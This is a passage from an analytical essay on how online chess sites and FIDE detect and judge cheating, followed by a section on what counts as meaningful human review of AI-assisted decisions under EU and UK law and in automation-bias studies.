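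When a player switches to another tab or program, which Chess.com calls "toggling", the browser can notify the chess site. A single switch is very weak evidence of cheating, so investigators compare the moves a player makes after switching with the player's other moves.

Suppose a player matches the engine on 24 of 30 moves made after toggling and on 15 of 30 others. If all 60 positions were equally hard, the gap would be about 2.4 standard deviations. But people tend to look away while the opponent is thinking, and they may come back to a position with an obvious reply. If an honest player would have made 22 matches in the first group and 16 in the second, the player's results are close to what honest play would produce.

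Players also switch windows to answer a message, change the music or adjust their streaming software. On some computers, just moving the mouse off the browser takes the focus away from the game. In the Lichess forum thread *Cheat detection source code*, a user said that a banned team-mate claimed he had only switched to YouTube. Readers can't verify this from the thread, but switching to YouTube would produce the same event as switching to Stockfish.

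An engine on a phone beside the keyboard causes no switch. A browser extension can also avoid one by reading the position from the page and marking the best move on the board. Chess.com bans extensions that analyse positions during play and says it can detect them, but doesn't explain how. A site could, for example, look for code or graphics that it didn't put on the page. However, ad blockers, translation tools and custom piece sets also change the page, and a player who studies finished games may forget to turn off an analysis tool before playing again.

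### New accounts and complaints

A cheat has little to lose on a new account, and someone whose account the site has closed needs a new one to keep playing. In August 2025, Chess.com worked on detecting players who cheat early in an account's history, and its *Fair Play Update* for that month reported a small increase in closures as a result. A strong club player who has never played online can also look like a cheat, because the site may start them far below their real strength, and they will then win nearly every game until their rating catches up.

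According to *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant*, Chess.com members filed 1,043,289 reports in June 2026, or about seven for every account the site closed for cheating or other fair-play violations. The ratio in May was almost the same. Several opponents may have reported the same account, so the ratio doesn't mean that six in seven reports were false. Still, David Smerdon's experiment gives a good reason not to count a report as evidence, because players who had blundered were the most likely to make accusations.

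Chess.com uses reports mainly to decide whose games to check. According to the *Fair Play Update* for March 2026, a report almost always triggers an automatic check of the reported player's games. This seems a sensible use of unreliable complaints, but players who are reported often will be checked more often, and each check is another chance of a false positive.

Several weak signals can make a strong case if they are independent. If a signal appears in 60% of cheaters and 10% of honest players, it raises the probability of cheating from 2%, Kenneth Regan's base rate for online play, to about 11%. A second independent signal of the same strength raises it to about 42%. But timing and window changes often have a common cause. A player who stops to answer a message both leaves the window and takes longer over the move, so treating the two signals as independent would count one interruption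 twice.

### Irwin and Kaladin

Lichess publishes the code of two of its detection programs. In the first, Irwin, Stockfish analyses a player's games and returns its preferred lines, and a neural network uses this analysis to assess whether the player cheated. According to the project page, *irwin*, the program marks cheats itself and helps moderators assess potential ones. It retrains about once a day to keep up with changing trends. The code dates from April 2017, and its last recorded change was in December 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms' *irwin*, an entry in an index of open-source software.

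Lichess's *Kaladin* describes a model intended to automate cheat detection. It is made of convolutional neural networks, which pick out local patterns and are best known from image recognition. Its input is the player's Insights, which are Lichess's summaries of a player's games, such as average centipawn loss or time per move in different phases. People around the world helped to check the model's output.

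According to a user in the forum thread *How Do Lichess Detect Cheater?*, Irwin looks for play typical of engines, and Kaladin for play untypical of the player. Kaladin might flag someone who has always lost 60 centipawns per move in endgames and suddenly loses 15, even if none of the games resembled Stockfish's. It might also flag an honest player who had spent the winter studying endgames.

Moderators have to tell those two people apart, and they can look at details a summary leaves out, such as the moves in a particular game. The protection they provide depends on how many cases they examine before a ban and how often they disagree with the program. Neither project page gives those numbers or an error rate.

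Daily retraining can also reinforce wrongful bans. A network of this kind learns from examples labelled "cheat" or "honest". If most labels come from earlier bans, an honest player whom Lichess wrongly banned becomes an example of cheating, and the next version is more likely to flag people who play the same way. Moderators can stop this only if they find the mistake. Confessions would give better labels, but few players confess. Games in which researchers choose who cheats, as Smerdon did, would be better still, because the researchers know who had help.

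Publishing the code lets outsiders look for such weaknesses, but they still don't see all the evidence. After a critic listed apparent false positives, one user replied in the thread *analysis of lichess cheating detection with machine learning* that Lichess might have caught some of those players through signals other than Irwin and Kaladin.

### The Hans Niemann report

On 4 September 2022, the American grandmaster Hans Niemann beat Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, at the Sinquefield Cup. Carlsen withdrew the next day, and Chess.com privately closed Niemann's account and cancelled his invitation to a million-dollar event. Niemann said publicly that he had cheated online when he was 12 and 16. He said he had never cheated while streaming, and had cheated for prize money only at 12. Chess.com published its *Hans Niemann Report* that October.

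Chess.com concluded that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, some of them when he was 17, including games in several prize events and 25 games that he streamed. It listed 112 suspect games from eleven events and matches, and in ten of the eleven it considered every game suspect.

The report's main measure is the "Strength Score", which runs from 0 to 150 and rises as a player's moves get closer to an engine's. Chess.com had seen people reach about 100 over several games, while pure engine play usually scores 125 to 150. Niemann's scores in the suspect events ranged from 63 to 86, well within what people can do. Grandmasters who had confessed to cheating scored from 70 to 103.

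Chess.com therefore had to rely on more than the score. It argued that one player was extremely unlikely to perform so well across so many games, and its analysts reviewed the moves by hand. Readers can't check how unlikely the results were, because the list omits Niemann's scores from honest online games at the same speed. Regan separately told the company that he believed Niemann had cheated in two Titled Tuesday events and in numerous matches in 2020. Chess.com also reports that Niemann confessed in a private call in 2020, and reproduces later messages in which he discussed his ban. Together, this evidence makes a fairly strong case that he cheated online more than he had admitted, although the exact number of games rests on the company's judgement. Chess.com found no evidence that he cheated online after August 2020.

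The evidence from window changes appears only in a letter to Niemann that the company attached to the report. Danny Rensch, a senior Chess.com executive, wrote that Niemann performed "much better while toggling to a different screen". He didn't say how often Niemann switched screens or how much better he played, and he didn't compare him with other players. Rensch also dated the match against Daniel Naroditsky to 28 July 2020, while the main list has games against Naroditsky on 11 April, so it's unclear which games the claim covers. Window changes may have been an important part of the investigation, but readers can't test that evidence from what was published.

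Chess.com had no window data or move times for games played over the board, and its system was designed for games of up to an hour per player, not for classical games lasting several hours. It called Niemann's rise unusually fast and his win over Carlsen suspicious. But in classical games against strong opponents since the start of 2022, his Strength Score ranked sixth among 13 comparable players. In a separate comparison of games since 2020, he had one of the lower shares of near-perfect games. The company said it knew of no concrete evidence that he had ever cheated in person.

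After round 3 in St. Louis, the organisers delayed the broadcast of the moves by 15 minutes, which would stop an accomplice from following the game live and sending help in time. Niemann's Strength Score fell from 97 in the first three rounds to 86 in the last six, the largest drop in the field. Alireza Firouzja's rose by even more, from 88 to 101, so swings of this size can evidently happen for reasons other than cheating. Carlsen's withdrawal had also disrupted the tournament at that point. Chess.com advised against drawing any conclusion from the figures.

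Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com, Hikaru Nakamura and others later that month for at least $100 million. In June 2023, a federal judge in Missouri dismissed his antitrust claims and declined to decide the claims under state law, such as defamation. The parties settled that August, and no court ruled on whether the findings about online play were correct. Chess.com restored Niemann's account but stood by its report, and Carlsen acknowledged there was no conclusive evidence of cheating in their game.

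### What Proctor watches

Proctor, a browser that the player installs, reduces the need to infer cheating from moves because it lets Chess.com's staff watch the player directly. According to *What is the Chess.com Proctor?*, it monitors the screen, running programs, cameras and sound. One camera shows the player's face. The other, usually a phone, stands diagonally behind the player and shows the desk, monitors and hands. Staff can ask the player to move a camera around the room, and *25% of Titled Tuesday Players Now Using Proctor* (2025) adds that they can review the recordings after an event.

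Chess.com introduced Proctor to a handful of players in December 2024 and made it mandatory for prize events on 2 September 2025. Some events remain exempt, including the Speed Chess Championship and Bullet Brawl. FIDE also announced that everyone in the main stage of the online qualifier for its Freestyle world championship in January 2026 had to use Proctor.

Kassa Korley of the Fair Play team described the first results in *Proctor Eliminates Most Cheating in Prize Events*. After Proctor became mandatory, Chess.com closed six accounts for violations seen on video, mostly people playing under someone else's name or getting advice from a person nearby. Between June and the time he wrote, staff found only one case of engine use on Proctor, and that was before the full rollout. Closures in prize events fell by half, and seven of them came from events that didn't use Proctor.

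These are the company's own figures, and there was no control group. The numbers are also small. If closures fell from 12 to 6, for instance, chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about one time in eight. Fewer closures could mean that cheats found ways around the cameras or stopped entering. The organiser of a prize event has little reason to care whether cheats turn honest or stay away, but the difference matters for chess as a whole.

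The total number of titled players losing their accounts hasn't clearly fallen. It was 16 in August 2025, 24 in September, 11 in December and 20 in May 2026. Most closures now come from ordinary rated games, which don't require Proctor. Korley attributes the increase in these closures to staff having more time to review those games. Some cheaters may also have moved to ordinary rated games, but the totals don't show whether they did.

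Chess.com could have run a proper test of Proctor in early 2025, when about a quarter of Titled Tuesday players used it, by choosing those players at random and treating the rest as a control group. It could still publish its estimates of surplus overperformance before and after September 2025. A clear fall in those estimates would be much better evidence than a fall in closures, which count only the cheats the site catches. Korley reports that suspicious overperformance has "nearly vanished" from prize events, but he doesn't give the numbers.

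Supervision can cause problems for honest players. Proctor runs slowly on some older computers, and internet restrictions in a few countries can block the login. Fabiano Caruana and Raunak Sadhwani complained publicly after receiving no points for a missed round at the 2026 Chess.com Open. Chess.com changed its rule so that titled players who lose their connection are paired in the next round, and said the problem had affected very few people, according to *State of Chess*.

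### Scanners, smart glasses and face recognition

In tournament halls, FIDE relies on searching players to prevent outside help that analysis of their moves would never detect. Officials scanned players, including the world champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, at the 2025 World Cup in Goa (photograph in Nair, 2025, *FIDE World Cup 2025*). At the 2026 Candidates Tournament in Cyprus, they used metal detectors and other scanners before and after every round.

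The statistics can't replace the searches. In the earlier example of a player rated 2100, one engine move per game raised the z-score by only 0.8 over a tournament. A scanner can find the device however rarely the player uses it, but it can't find a friend in the audience who signals by hand. A check at the entrance will also miss a phone that someone hid inside the building beforehand, though the second scan, after the round, may catch a player who picked up the phone and still has it.

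Smart glasses are harder to deal with. Meta has sold a pair with a display inside one lens since September 2025, and a player wearing something similar could read a move while appearing to look at the board. A metal detector may also react to ordinary spectacles, so an arbiter would have to inspect the glasses. Online, Proctor's front camera shows the player's whole face, but staff could easily miss a display meant only for the wearer. Organisers can't ban all glasses, because many players need them to see the board.

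Timur Turlov, the head of Kazakhstan's chess federation, proposed using face recognition to limit each person to one account for competitive online play. He made the proposal in a September 2026 debate between candidates for FIDE president, as reported in World Chess' *Turlov Wants Facial Recognition And AI In FIDE War On Chess Cheating*. He compared it to opening a bank account in Kazakhstan by taking a photo with a phone. FIDE's General Assembly then elected him president, according to ChessBase's *Main decisions of the FIDE General Assembly 2026* (2026).

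Face recognition could stop someone from playing under another person's name, which FIDE's *FPL Regulations 2024* (2024) also treat as cheating. It could also make it harder for banned players to return with new accounts. FIDE would have to store face data from players in many countries, including children, and protect it under different privacy laws. The check would establish only who was playing, so a verified player could still read moves from a phone. Turlov accepted that no system would eliminate cheating.

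## How fair-play panels reach a verdict

A program or a group of people decides whether the evidence proves cheating. Chess.com decides in private and closes a titled player's account only if its committee is unanimous. FIDE holds something closer to a trial, publishes its reasons, and can convict on a two-to-one vote.

### Chess.com's committee

Most account closures never go to a panel. According to *Titled Review Process Explained* (Korley, 2025), software makes 90% of closures by itself. At that rate, software closed about 134,000 of the 148,623 accounts closed in June 2026. The company could hardly have people review every case. Spending half an hour on each of that month's closures would take about 74,000 hours, and a team of 30 works about 5,000 hours a month.

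Chess.com doesn't leave titled players' cases to software, because these players play so well without help. A committee of eight analysts, who are titled players, statisticians or both, goes through thousands of reports on players' games and watches prize events live. If any analyst sees a strong case, the team writes it up and the assigned analysts each reach their own decision, mostly without meeting. The week's three or four most prominent cases go to a meeting, where each takes 30 to 60 minutes. One side presents the strongest arguments for closing the account, another presents those against, and the others ask questions. They then vote for "conclusive cheating", "inconclusive" or "no concern". A single vote for either of the last two keeps the account open, though the team may go on watching the player.

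Requiring all eight analysts to agree protects honest players but lets some cheats escape. If each analyst had a 90% chance of recognising a particular cheat and they judged independently, all eight would recognise him only 43% of the time. The protection for honest players is harder to calculate. Eight independent analysts who each had a 10% chance of wrongly condemning an honest player would all do so once in 100 million cases, but these eight work from the same reports and use the same measures, so a misleading report could persuade all of them at once.

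Korley doesn't mention any chance for the player to answer the evidence before the vote, though a committee member argues against closure. The player learns of a closure by email. Chess.com makes the closure public if the cheating was in a prize event or on a second-chance account, unless the player is under 18. Until July 2024, it handled the vast majority of titled closures privately, according to *Fair Play Titled Player Closure Process*.

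*Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* explains that the team that reviews fair-play cases also decides the appeals. *Chess.com Prize Events* lets players in those events appeal a disqualification or suspension to a committee that includes an independent arbiter or titled player from outside the company, and they get a written answer within a week. It isn't obvious why players who lose their accounts should have less protection than players penalized in prize events.

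### From complaint to judgment at FIDE

Anyone with a FIDE identity number can file a complaint, but it must be in writing, on a set form, and give reasons. FIDE treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it rests only on someone playing better than their rating, and may warn the person who filed it. Arbiters can also report a case, and the Fair Play Commission can open one itself.

The commission can appoint an investigatory panel of up to three of its members. The panel looks at physical evidence, witness statements and statistics, and may ask grandmasters for an opinion. Kenneth Regan suggests in ChessBase's *Prof. Regan’s statistical system* that a screening score under 60 may justify dismissing a complaint if there is no more specific evidence for it.

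If the panel unanimously finds that there was no cheating or too little evidence, the case ends. Otherwise the panel must inform the player in writing, allow a reply, and send the commission a report with a proposed penalty. The commission then decides by majority vote whether to forward the case to the Ethics and Disciplinary Commission, where a chamber, typically of three people, gives the verdict. The player can appeal to a second chamber within 21 days, and then to CAS, the sports arbitration court.

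A single dissenting member therefore has different power in the two systems. On Chess.com's committee, one analyst who doubts that the player cheated can keep the account open. On FIDE's investigatory panel, one member who suspects cheating can stop the other two from dismissing the case. In the chamber that gives the verdict, the other members can outvote one who believes the player.

### Comfortable satisfaction

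FIDE's chambers convict if the evidence meets the standard of "comfortable satisfaction", which the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) also uses. This standard is stricter than the usual civil one, under which a claim only has to be more likely than not, but less strict than proof beyond reasonable doubt, which the go league's appeals commission required in Carlo Metta's case. Several pieces of circumstantial evidence can together meet FIDE's standard even if none would be enough alone.

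FIDE expresses the standard of proof as a percentage only for statistical evidence. Chambers that weigh evidence such as phones and witness testimony don't give a percentage, and their members can disagree sharply about the same evidence. In July 2025 a chamber banned Li Haoyu, a Chinese player, for six months for sandbagging, or deliberately losing to lower one's rating. He had lost every game against rated opponents in two tournaments, often with plenty of time left on his clock, and his rating had fallen from 2379 to 1979. Chessdom's *Li Haoyu with a 6 months worldwide ban* (2025) reprints the decision. Two members found the offence proved beyond any reasonable doubt. The third, Khaled Arfa, who also later dissented in the Kramnik case, thought the evidence didn't meet even the lower standard of comfortable satisfaction, partly because the player had returned to competitive chess only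 in 2022, after ten years away.

Regan had called the results markedly weak but warned that his model hadn't been validated for unusually bad play. The majority left his report out because the investigators hadn't relied on it, but Arfa used it as a reason for doubt.

### When the player has to prove innocence

Normally the accuser has to prove the case, but a z-score above FIDE's threshold for statistics alone shifts that burden to the player.

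The rule has a practical justification, because a cheat who gets signals from a friend may leave no evidence except the moves. If investigators always had to show how the help arrived, no score could ever lead to a ban. Players may also know things that investigators don't, such as how much they trained or how they prepared an opening. The rule has some precedent in other sports. FIDE's investigators in the Li case cited a CAS ruling that a player can be responsible for "presumed" match manipulation when nobody can prove actual manipulation.

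An honest player can't produce evidence of a signal that nobody sent, but they can challenge the calculation, for example by showing that their rating was out of date or that the investigators chose only their best games. This helps if the score is wrong, but not if the score is correct and the player was lucky, because then the only difference between that player and a cheat is that the player's denial is true.

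Very few honest players should reach the in-person threshold by luck alone, so the rule seems defensible if the model and ratings are accurate. A fast-improving junior with an outdated rating is at greater risk, and would need to find an expert able to check Regan's work. FIDE doesn't list what counts as a successful rebuttal, and it handles these cases under a fast-track procedure, though a player who has to find a statistician might well want more time.

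### Iulia Osmak and the missing appeal

In March 2021, the Ukrainian international master Iulia Osmak won the women's rapid title at the FIDE World University Championship, an online event, with 4.5 points from five games. Doggers reports in *FIDE World University Championship Participants Disqualified Without 'Proof Of Actual Cheating'* that she lost the title within days, after the tournament's fair-play panel disqualified her and 19 others out of almost 900 players. FIDE changed her five games in the final to losses.

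The panel used Regan's statistics, data from the playing site Tornelo, webcam footage and the opinions of grandmasters. It reported spending more than 70 hours on 5,036 games. At 70 hours, that is about 50 seconds per game, so people could have looked closely at only a small share of them. Under the rules, a disqualification for a "suspected" violation was not a claim of actual cheating, and no appeal was allowed.

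Several sources told Doggers that two of the four panel members voted to disqualify Osmak, one voted against and one abstained. The same vote on Chess.com's committee would have left her account open. David Cordover, the panel member who ran Tornelo, said his site's figures were normal for a strong international master, although those figures were rudimentary and did not account for rating. Osmak mentioned a high score in Regan's analysis. She also wondered whether the panel had held it against her that she forgot to unmute her microphone in one game and sometimes looked away from the screen. She said she looked away because she has very limited vision in one eye.

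Her university coach, the grandmaster Bartlomiej Macieja, reviewed the panel's evidence and interviewed her, which the panel hadn't done. He found no violation. He admitted that he wasn't independent and that his findings didn't prove her innocent.

Cordover told FIDE that the process gave the panel great power without making it accountable to anyone, and said he knew of three obvious false positives in just a few recent FIDE events. Emil Sutovsky, FIDE's director-general, agreed that the procedures had to improve but said FIDE was ready to defend the decision before CAS.

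An organiser can't leave a weekend tournament unresolved for months, so it is reasonable to have a quick way to remove suspected cheats, but a decision made that quickly should be provisional. FIDE could have withheld the title while a second panel heard from Osmak. Instead, the careful wording about suspicion made the disqualification easier to impose but not much less damaging, since few people who hear that a champion has lost her title will distinguish suspicion from a finding of cheating. FIDE's 2024 regulations still let officials treat online cheating as having occurred when the statistics fall short, if video, expert opinion or other circumstances support the suspicion.

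### Kirill Shevchenko's phone

The case of Kirill Shevchenko, a grandmaster in the world's top 100, depended very little on his moves. During the Spanish Team Championship in October 2024, staff found a phone in a toilet, with a handwritten note asking people not to touch it. After the chief arbiter had the toilet locked, officials saw Shevchenko try the door and leave without using another toilet that was open. His first two opponents had already complained about how often he left the board.

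Within days he admitted using the phone during his game against Francisco Vallejo Pons. He said he had opened Lichess on it but denied using an engine. In FIDE's *Alleged cheating at the Spanish Team Championship*, the first chamber found that Regan's analysis couldn't settle whether he had used one. One engine produced a z-score above 2.5, the level at which a score can support other evidence, but the newer engines all gave lower scores. In March 2025 the chamber convicted him of attempting to cheat, banned him for three years with one year suspended, and let him keep his grandmaster title.

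Both sides appealed. The Fair Play Commission noted that three of eight statistical tests would exceed 2.5 if only the Vallejo game were counted. But it conceded that investigators may not pick out one game and ignore the other five tests, so it couldn't use the statistics against him. It added that the statistics didn't clear him either. That is a fair reading of weak evidence, since help on a few moves would probably not show up in two games.

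The appeal chamber decided in August 2025 that the confession was enough. In the ruling, which Chessdom's *Three-year worldwide ban for Kirill Shevchenko, Grandmaster title is revoked* (2025) reprints, it held that FIDE's code treats even an attempt as cheating. It upheld the ban and revoked Shevchenko's grandmaster title, as FIDE had done with two other grandmasters. The chamber gave no weight to a second phone a cleaner had reportedly found, because nobody had shown it any evidence of the phone.

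### When the statistics supported a conviction

Regan's score played a larger part in the case of Joeri Harreman, a 19-year-old Dutch player with a national rating below 1700. *FIDE Bans Dutch Teenager After Phone Found Hidden In Sock* (TarjeiJS, 2025) describes his tournament in Vlissingen in August 2024. In round five he beat an opponent rated 2248, who reported his suspicions. In round six he played on a broadcast board, where players had to pass a metal detector, and lost easily. In round seven he played away from the broadcast boards, and arbiters stopped him on his way back from the toilet. He refused a scan several times before they found a phone in his sock, and he wouldn't unlock it.

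A Dutch federation court cleared him of cheating because it couldn't establish that he had used the phone or meant to. It punished him only for having the phone with him. That court didn't yet have Regan's report, which later put his z-score above 2.5. FIDE's chamber, which had the report, convicted him of cheating and of failing to cooperate, and banned him for three years, with one year suspended.

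A rough calculation shows how much such a score can strengthen a case. Suppose the phone and the refusals make it 80% likely that a player cheated, and one cheat in five scores 2.5 or more. Only one honest performance in 161 scores that high, so the score raises the probability to just over 99%, the level at which FIDE places comfortable satisfaction. Harreman's defence, that his rating rested on very few games, is a serious one. An honest player who is really 200 points stronger than their rating might reach 2.5 in about one of every 18 events with 200 relevant moves each, which would make the score much weaker evidence.

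The reasons that TarjeiJS quotes from the ruling are mainly about the hidden phone and the refusals. The chamber argued that an innocent player could have let the arbiters examine the phone. People have other reasons to keep a phone private, so refusing to unlock it is weaker evidence than hiding it in a sock.

In other cases, the statistics made little or no difference. FIDE's *Alleged Cheating at 'Ljubljana Chess Festival 2025'* (2026) concerns a minor who hid a phone in his shoe with the position from his game open on it. The chamber banned him for two years and considered Regan's report irrelevant. A normal statistical result may not help a player either. *Belgian IM Handed 1-Year FIDE Ban After Refusing Body Scan* reports that Regan found nothing unusual in the games of Docx, an international master who refused to be scanned. The investigators still thought cheating was the most likely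 reason for his refusal, but the chamber punished him for refusing the scan, not for cheating.

### How often are the panels wrong?

Neither Chess.com nor FIDE publishes an error rate for its verdicts. Chess.com says it has received hundreds of confessions, but it closed about 314,000 accounts in the first three months of 2025 alone. The seven confessions it prints are all from titled players, at least four of whom ask for another chance or for their account back. An innocent player who believed that confessing could get them reinstated would also have a reason to confess.

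Successful appeals suggest only a minimum rate of wrongful closures. If each of the roughly 56 appeals that Chess.com granted in those three months corrected a mistake, at least one closure in about 5,600 was wrong. But the published figures would be the same if 1% of closures (3,140 accounts) were wrong, half of those players appealed, and Chess.com turned down about 1,500 of them.

Chess.com calls its rate of false positives "intentional". If it demanded more evidence, it would almost never close an honest account, but tens of thousands of cheats would continue to play. If the rate is intentional, Chess.com presumably has an estimate of it, but it says publicly only that the number of false positives is very small.

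FIDE's conviction rate is no better as a measure. FIDE's *List of Decisions* includes 16 cases that the Fair Play Commission brought between 2019 and 2025, not all of them about engines. Fourteen ended in a guilty verdict, one in a split verdict and one in an acquittal. The rate may be high because the chambers are too ready to convict, or because the commission forwards only strong cases.

Outsiders have reviewed Chess.com's methods at least twice. Natesh Pillai's review in 2016 confirmed that the system worked as the company intended, which doesn't show how often it was wrong. US Chess, the American federation, endorsed the system in June 2020 after statisticians on its ratings committee examined it. Neither review comes with a public error rate. Leading grandmasters have also seen the methods, after signing confidentiality agreements. There seems to be no independent audit of FIDE's verdicts,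 and the Council decisions that FIDE (2026) lists up to 24 November don't include one.

An outside statistician could run such an audit by mixing real cases with games whose history is known, such as those from before strong engines existed or from experiments like David Smerdon's. The honest games would have to include some that look suspicious, because panels rarely see ordinary ones. If a committee judged 300 such honest files without condemning anyone, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that it condemns fewer than 1% of honest players with similar files. Chess.com's committee discusses only three or four cases at each weekly meeting, so it would have to judge most of the files outside meetings, as it already does with most real ones. The software that makes 90% of the closures could process far more files in a day.

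## What counts as real judgment by a human reviewer

Real judgment by a reviewer is harder to define than engine use in chess, where a player either consulted an engine or didn't, even when no panel can prove which. The reviewer has to pay attention to the item, be able to judge it, form that judgment independently of the AI, and have the authority to act on it. Meeting one of these requirements doesn't guarantee meeting the next.

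### From attention to authority

Attention means looking at the material the decision depends on. For the earlier physiotherapy claim, that material is the attachments where the referral should be, not just the AI's summary of them. A trainee may read every attachment and still lack the ability to judge the claim, because she doesn't know that a hospital discharge letter can count as a referral.

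An experienced officer knows this, but he may still fail to form an independent judgment. He reads "no referral" at the top of the screen, opens the attachments, sees the discharge letter and takes it for routine paperwork, because he already expects to refuse. If the AI had proposed payment, he would have recognised the letter at once.

A judgment is independent if the reviewer would have reached the same conclusion from the same file even if the AI had proposed the opposite. This test is slightly too strict for close cases, where a sensible person gives some weight to a reliable adviser. But when the evidence in the file is clear, the AI's proposal shouldn't change the reviewer's conclusion.

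A reviewer can also reach an independent judgment but be unable to act on it. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, gives the example of a manager who receives an automatic alert about an underperforming employee. The manager sees immediately that the system has linked the alert to the wrong person, but nobody has explained how to correct it. Formal authority may not be enough either. Staff at Polish job centres could change the category an algorithm gave to an unemployed person, but their handbook warned that the system recorded every change. They rarely made changes because they feared punishment if they were wrong.

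An employer can test reviewers' knowledge, check who has permission to change a decision, and record which files people open. Independence is the hardest of the four to verify. Each reviewer sees a file with only one proposal attached, so nobody can observe what that reviewer would have decided if the proposal had been different.

### European law on token involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation can avoid the restriction by involving a human, so it has an incentive to exaggerate what the human does. European regulators anticipated this in guidelines they adopted in 2017. As the Dutch Data Protection Authority quotes them, an organisation can't escape the rule by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than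 "a token gesture". The reviewer must be competent, have the authority to change the decision, and consider all the relevant data.

A decision can still fall under the rule on automated decisions when a human makes the final call. According to Rijo (2026), *Explaining automated decision-making*, the EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. That phrase describes something close to deference, but it sets no threshold a bank could measure.

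The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the human reviewers more closely in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its risk team had investigated and two employees had to agree on each deactivation. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not. Uber hadn't shown what qualifications the employees had or that anyone had talked to the drivers before deciding, and the court concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. In a second ruling that day, it ordered Uber to tell drivers more about its automated systems.

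The court inferred token involvement from what Uber had failed to prove. It didn't test the employees' judgment or say what share of the software's flags they would have had to reject. The ruling is still useful for designing checks on reviewers because it puts the burden on the company to show what its reviewers did. A procedure that names two human approvers proves little without that evidence.

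Uber's much larger penalty in 2026 doesn't help to define token review, because the decision rests on a complete absence of human intervention, as CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, explains. The Dutch regulator fined the company €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. It has appealed, and there is no final judgment yet, as the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes.

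### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

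These duties cover a reviewer's ability and authority quite well, but they cover much less of what the reviewer does with a particular file. Well-trained reviewers with a clear screen and a working override button could still approve everything unread. When a system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other biometric features, the Act generally requires two competent people to verify each match separately, but it doesn't specify how to establish that both of them looked at it.

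These rules do not apply yet. Under a 2026 amendment, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

### The UK's five criteria

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers may specify by regulation which cases count. These provisions have applied since 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

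The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, has filled in some of the detail. In the draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), it expects the human to

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
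- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions would have had no human involvement. The organisation should also keep a record of how the human was involved. In *AdTech 3.0* (November 2026), the ICO still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

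Neither EU nor UK law sets a test for telling a reviewer who judges from one who defers. The Dutch regulator's draft guidance comes closest. It suggests that employers track how often reviewers reject the algorithm's output, ask reviewers to decide some cases before seeing that output, and insert false outputs to see whether reviewers object, but it sets no pass mark for any of these checks. The regulator published its final guidance in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention in automated decision making*.

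### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Experiments can measure a reviewer's independence in a way that no regulator currently does. Researchers give some people correct AI advice and others wrong advice on the same cases, so any systematic difference in their answers comes from the advice.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested how deliberate errors in ChatGPT's advice affected 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, and they were free to ignore the advice. Each worked through six written cases. Half of the doctors received advice without errors, and the other half received advice with errors in three of the cases. The average score was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a gap of about 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.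 Training in AI didn't make the doctors immune to bad advice. But since the first group received good advice rather than none, part of the gap may be due to help that the second group didn't get.

A larger American experiment avoids that problem because it also measured how the clinicians did alone. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Advice from a reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Advice from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. Showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model barely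 helped, and their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points.

Rosbach and colleagues (2025) tracked more directly how individuals changed their minds. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. The AI improved their estimates overall, but experts also abandoned correct estimates after seeing wrong suggestions, at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Committing to an answer first may have protected the experts' judgment somewhat, but the task is too different from those in the other studies for a direct comparison.

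The best-known figures come from an earlier German study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
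|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the correct grade, but even they were wrong more often than not. A hospital that recorded only the cases with correct suggestions would have judged all three groups about equally good.

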